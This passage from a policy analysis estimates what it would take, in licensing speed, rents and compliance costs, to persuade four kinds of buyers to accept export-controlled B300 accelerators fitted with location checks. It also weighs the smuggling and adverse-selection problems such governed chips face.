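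Companies report much longer waits. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% of respondents had average waits of more than 180 days, and 33% had waits of more than 300. The law generally gives BIS 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and those with the worst delays had the most reason to respond. The US-China Business Council (2026), which represents American companies that do business in China, found some applications still pending after one to two years.

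A neocloud that is waiting for 10,000 B300s and expects to rent them out 70% of the time would lose 10,000 × 730 hours × 0.7, or 5.11 million chip-hours, for each month of delay. The table values these hours at three rents: the lowest in GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, the late-November US rent mentioned earlier, and the higher estimate in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

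| B300 rent per hour | Revenue lost per month | Per chip |
|---|---|---|
| $3.51 | $17.9 million | $1,790 |
| $7.19 | $36.7 million | $3,670 |
| $10.85 | $55.4 million | $5,540 |

If a third of this revenue is a real loss, as in the earlier example of priority supply, each month of waiting costs roughly $600 to $1,800 per chip. Cutting the wait from 76 days to 38 would be worth $750 to $2,300 per chip, about as much as the earlier cash inducement.

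This reward would cost the government very little. Twenty more licensing officers at $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year, while saving one month would be worth about $12 million to this neocloud alone at the middle rent. But BIS would have to recruit those officers after the Commerce Department lost about a fifth of its staff. The reward also works only while ordinary licences stay slow, which gives officials a reason not to speed them up.

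### Four buyers compared

The table applies the earlier inequality to four buyers, using the most realistic ungoverned alternative for each. All figures are in dollars per chip.

| | US hyperscale cloud | Southeast Asian neocloud | Gulf state buyer | Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative to a governed B300 | Same chip, check switched off | Ascend 950DT | No chip | Smuggled B300 |
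| Performance advantage | 0 | 27,000 to 88,000 | 54,000 to 110,000 | 0 |
| Price difference | 0 | −20,000 to −8,000 | −40,000 | 56,000 to 181,000 |
| Compliance cost | −90 to −30 | −3,000 to −300 | −3,000 | −3,000 to −300 |
| Inducement | 0 | 600 to 1,800 | 600 to 1,800 | 0 |
| Expected loss avoided | 0 | 0 to 2,000 | 0 | 0 to 15,000 |
| Dislike of monitoring that tips the choice | −90 to −30 | 4,600 to 83,500 | 11,600 to 68,800 | 53,000 to 195,700 |

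The performance figures assume that a B300's rent starts at $3.51 or $7.19 an hour and falls steadily to zero over five years, bringing in a total of about $54,000 or $110,000. An Ascend does between 20% and 50% of the B300's work, with the lower figure based on processing speed and the higher on memory bandwidth. The inducement is a licence that arrives one month sooner. The Gulf buyer's compliance cost is mostly the return it gives up by investing in the United States.

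The expected losses are the weakest figures. For the neocloud, the upper figure assumes a 5% chance of a $40,000 penalty per chip for using Ascends, because nobody seems to have estimated the real risk. For smuggled chips, three American cases give a rough guide. Prosecutors allege that $510 million of servers reached China in one case. *5G CATS* describes a second, in which prosecutors allege that more than $300 million of servers were sent there. Gomes cites a third, in which a network smuggled at least $160 million of chips. Together these come to about 6% of the estimated value of smuggled chips, which is $16.5 billion based on Epoch AI's median estimate and a price of $25,000 per H100-equivalent. The prosecutions also target sellers, so a buyer in China that has already received its chips may lose nothing.

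In the last row, one end of each range combines all the assumptions least favorable to the governed chip, and the other end combines all the most favorable ones. Most buyers should fall well inside the range.

The American cloud company needs only a small inducement. Its threshold is slightly negative because it can use the same chip without the check and currently gets nothing for accepting it. If the check drove away 1% of its business, it would lose $540 to $1,100 per chip, so about $1,200 would compensate it. If its customers don't care about the check, $100 would be enough.

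An ordinary Southeast Asian neocloud would usually choose the governed chip, even if it disliked monitoring as much as sovereign-cloud customers dislike foreign control. The exception is a small neocloud that mainly runs trained models, in a period of low rents. It would choose the governed chip only if avoiding monitoring were worth less than $4,600 to it. If avoiding monitoring were worth $6,000, it would need another $1,400, or a licence about ten weeks sooner.

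A neocloud that depends on Chinese tenants would lose $32,000 to $66,000 per chip if accepting the checks left 60% of its capacity empty. Someone who buys chips to resell in China would be even harder to win over. If the reseller kept a third of April's $56,000 markup on a smuggled B300, the government would have to pay almost $19,000 per chip to match it. Because the government could not single out the smugglers, it would have to pay every buyer, which would come to about $19 billion for a million chips.

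For the Gulf buyer, the realistic alternative is to go without, because Huawei cannot supply chips on the scale the buyer wants. Electricity would lower the threshold by about $5,000 but leave it positive. This calculation treats the buyer as a business, but a state may refuse for political reasons.

The Chinese laboratory has the highest threshold because smuggled chips are expensive, but its inducement is zero because Washington does not offer it the B300. BIS also rejected applications by ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million accelerators in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*.

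The Chinese government can also block imports of chips that the US has approved for export. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

### How sensitive are the results?

As a middle case for the neocloud, suppose the B300's work is worth $80,000, the Ascend does 35% as much work and costs $14,000 less, and compliance costs $1,000. Faster licensing is worth $1,200 and the avoided loss $1,000. The threshold is then $39,200. The table changes one assumption at a time to show which matter most.

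| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | $39,200 |
| No inducement | $38,000 |
| Ascend does 60% of the B300's work | $19,200 |
| Ascend does 84% | $0 |
| Scarcity raises the value of the B300's work to $110,000 | $58,700 |
| B300 arrives a year later than the Ascend | $24,800 |
| Chips last three years instead of five | $18,400 |
| 50% chance that the buyer's government blocks the B300 | −$800 |

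As in the earlier example, the inducement matters much less than the performance lead. If the Ascend gains one and a half percentage points on the B300, that cancels the benefit of licensing a month faster. The inducement can still decide the choice for buyers who are close to switching, and there will be more such buyers if Huawei catches up.

Tighter supply makes a chip's computation more valuable and Ascend chips harder to buy, but it also weakens the American offer if a governed chip arrives a year late. Long waits could therefore undo much of what a good inducement achieves.

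A shorter life makes the governed chip less attractive because the buyer has less time to benefit from its higher speed. Evidence from 2026 suggested that chips were holding their value for longer. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents for several Nvidia chips were 9–143% higher than a steady six-year decline would imply. But the technology site iXBT notes that H100 and B200 rents dropped about 23% in the first quarter before recovering.

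A ban by the buyer's own government reduces a governed chip's appeal the most. A 50% risk of losing the chip's $80,000 of work has an expected cost of $40,000, which exceeds the threshold. If the ban were certain, offsetting it would take more than the chip's full price, and no payment would help if customs officers stopped every delivery.

### Buyers whom inducements cannot reach

Adverse selection remains a serious objection to inducements because the buyers who matter most for safety, such as smugglers and military organisations, are also the hardest to persuade.

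Supporters reply that moving everyone else to governed chips makes these buyers easier to find. Suppose there are 10 million recent accelerators in the world and smugglers have diverted 300,000. An inspector who checks chips at random will find a diverted one 3% of the time. If 95% of honest owners accept location checks and the inspector ignores every chip that passes, 785,000 chips remain, and 38% of them are diverted. Each inspection is then almost 13 times as likely to find one.

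This works only if the inspector knows which chips exist and smugglers can't fake the checks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a census of existing chips, based on chipmakers' records and government registries, and then a recall of some chips to add security features. It suggests that unaccounted-for computing power could shrink to a level comparable with marginal sources such as consumer chips. That would become harder as the stock of chips without these features grew.

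Inducements can also affect evaders through their suppliers. A neocloud that wants faster licences would have a reason to turn away companies barred from buying chips, even if those companies could never qualify for inducements themselves.

Finding a diverted chip doesn't stop it from working, and smugglers have already moved enough chips to China to fill more than six clusters of 100,000 H100s, based on Epoch AI's estimate. Chinese-made accelerators would not appear in an American registry.

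The objection matters more when a dangerous project needs fewer chips. A project that needs 100,000 new accelerators has to find suppliers, and becomes more expensive and conspicuous as honest neoclouds accept checks. A group that needs only a few hundred could use old chips or a small smuggled shipment, so even 95% coverage might not slow it down.
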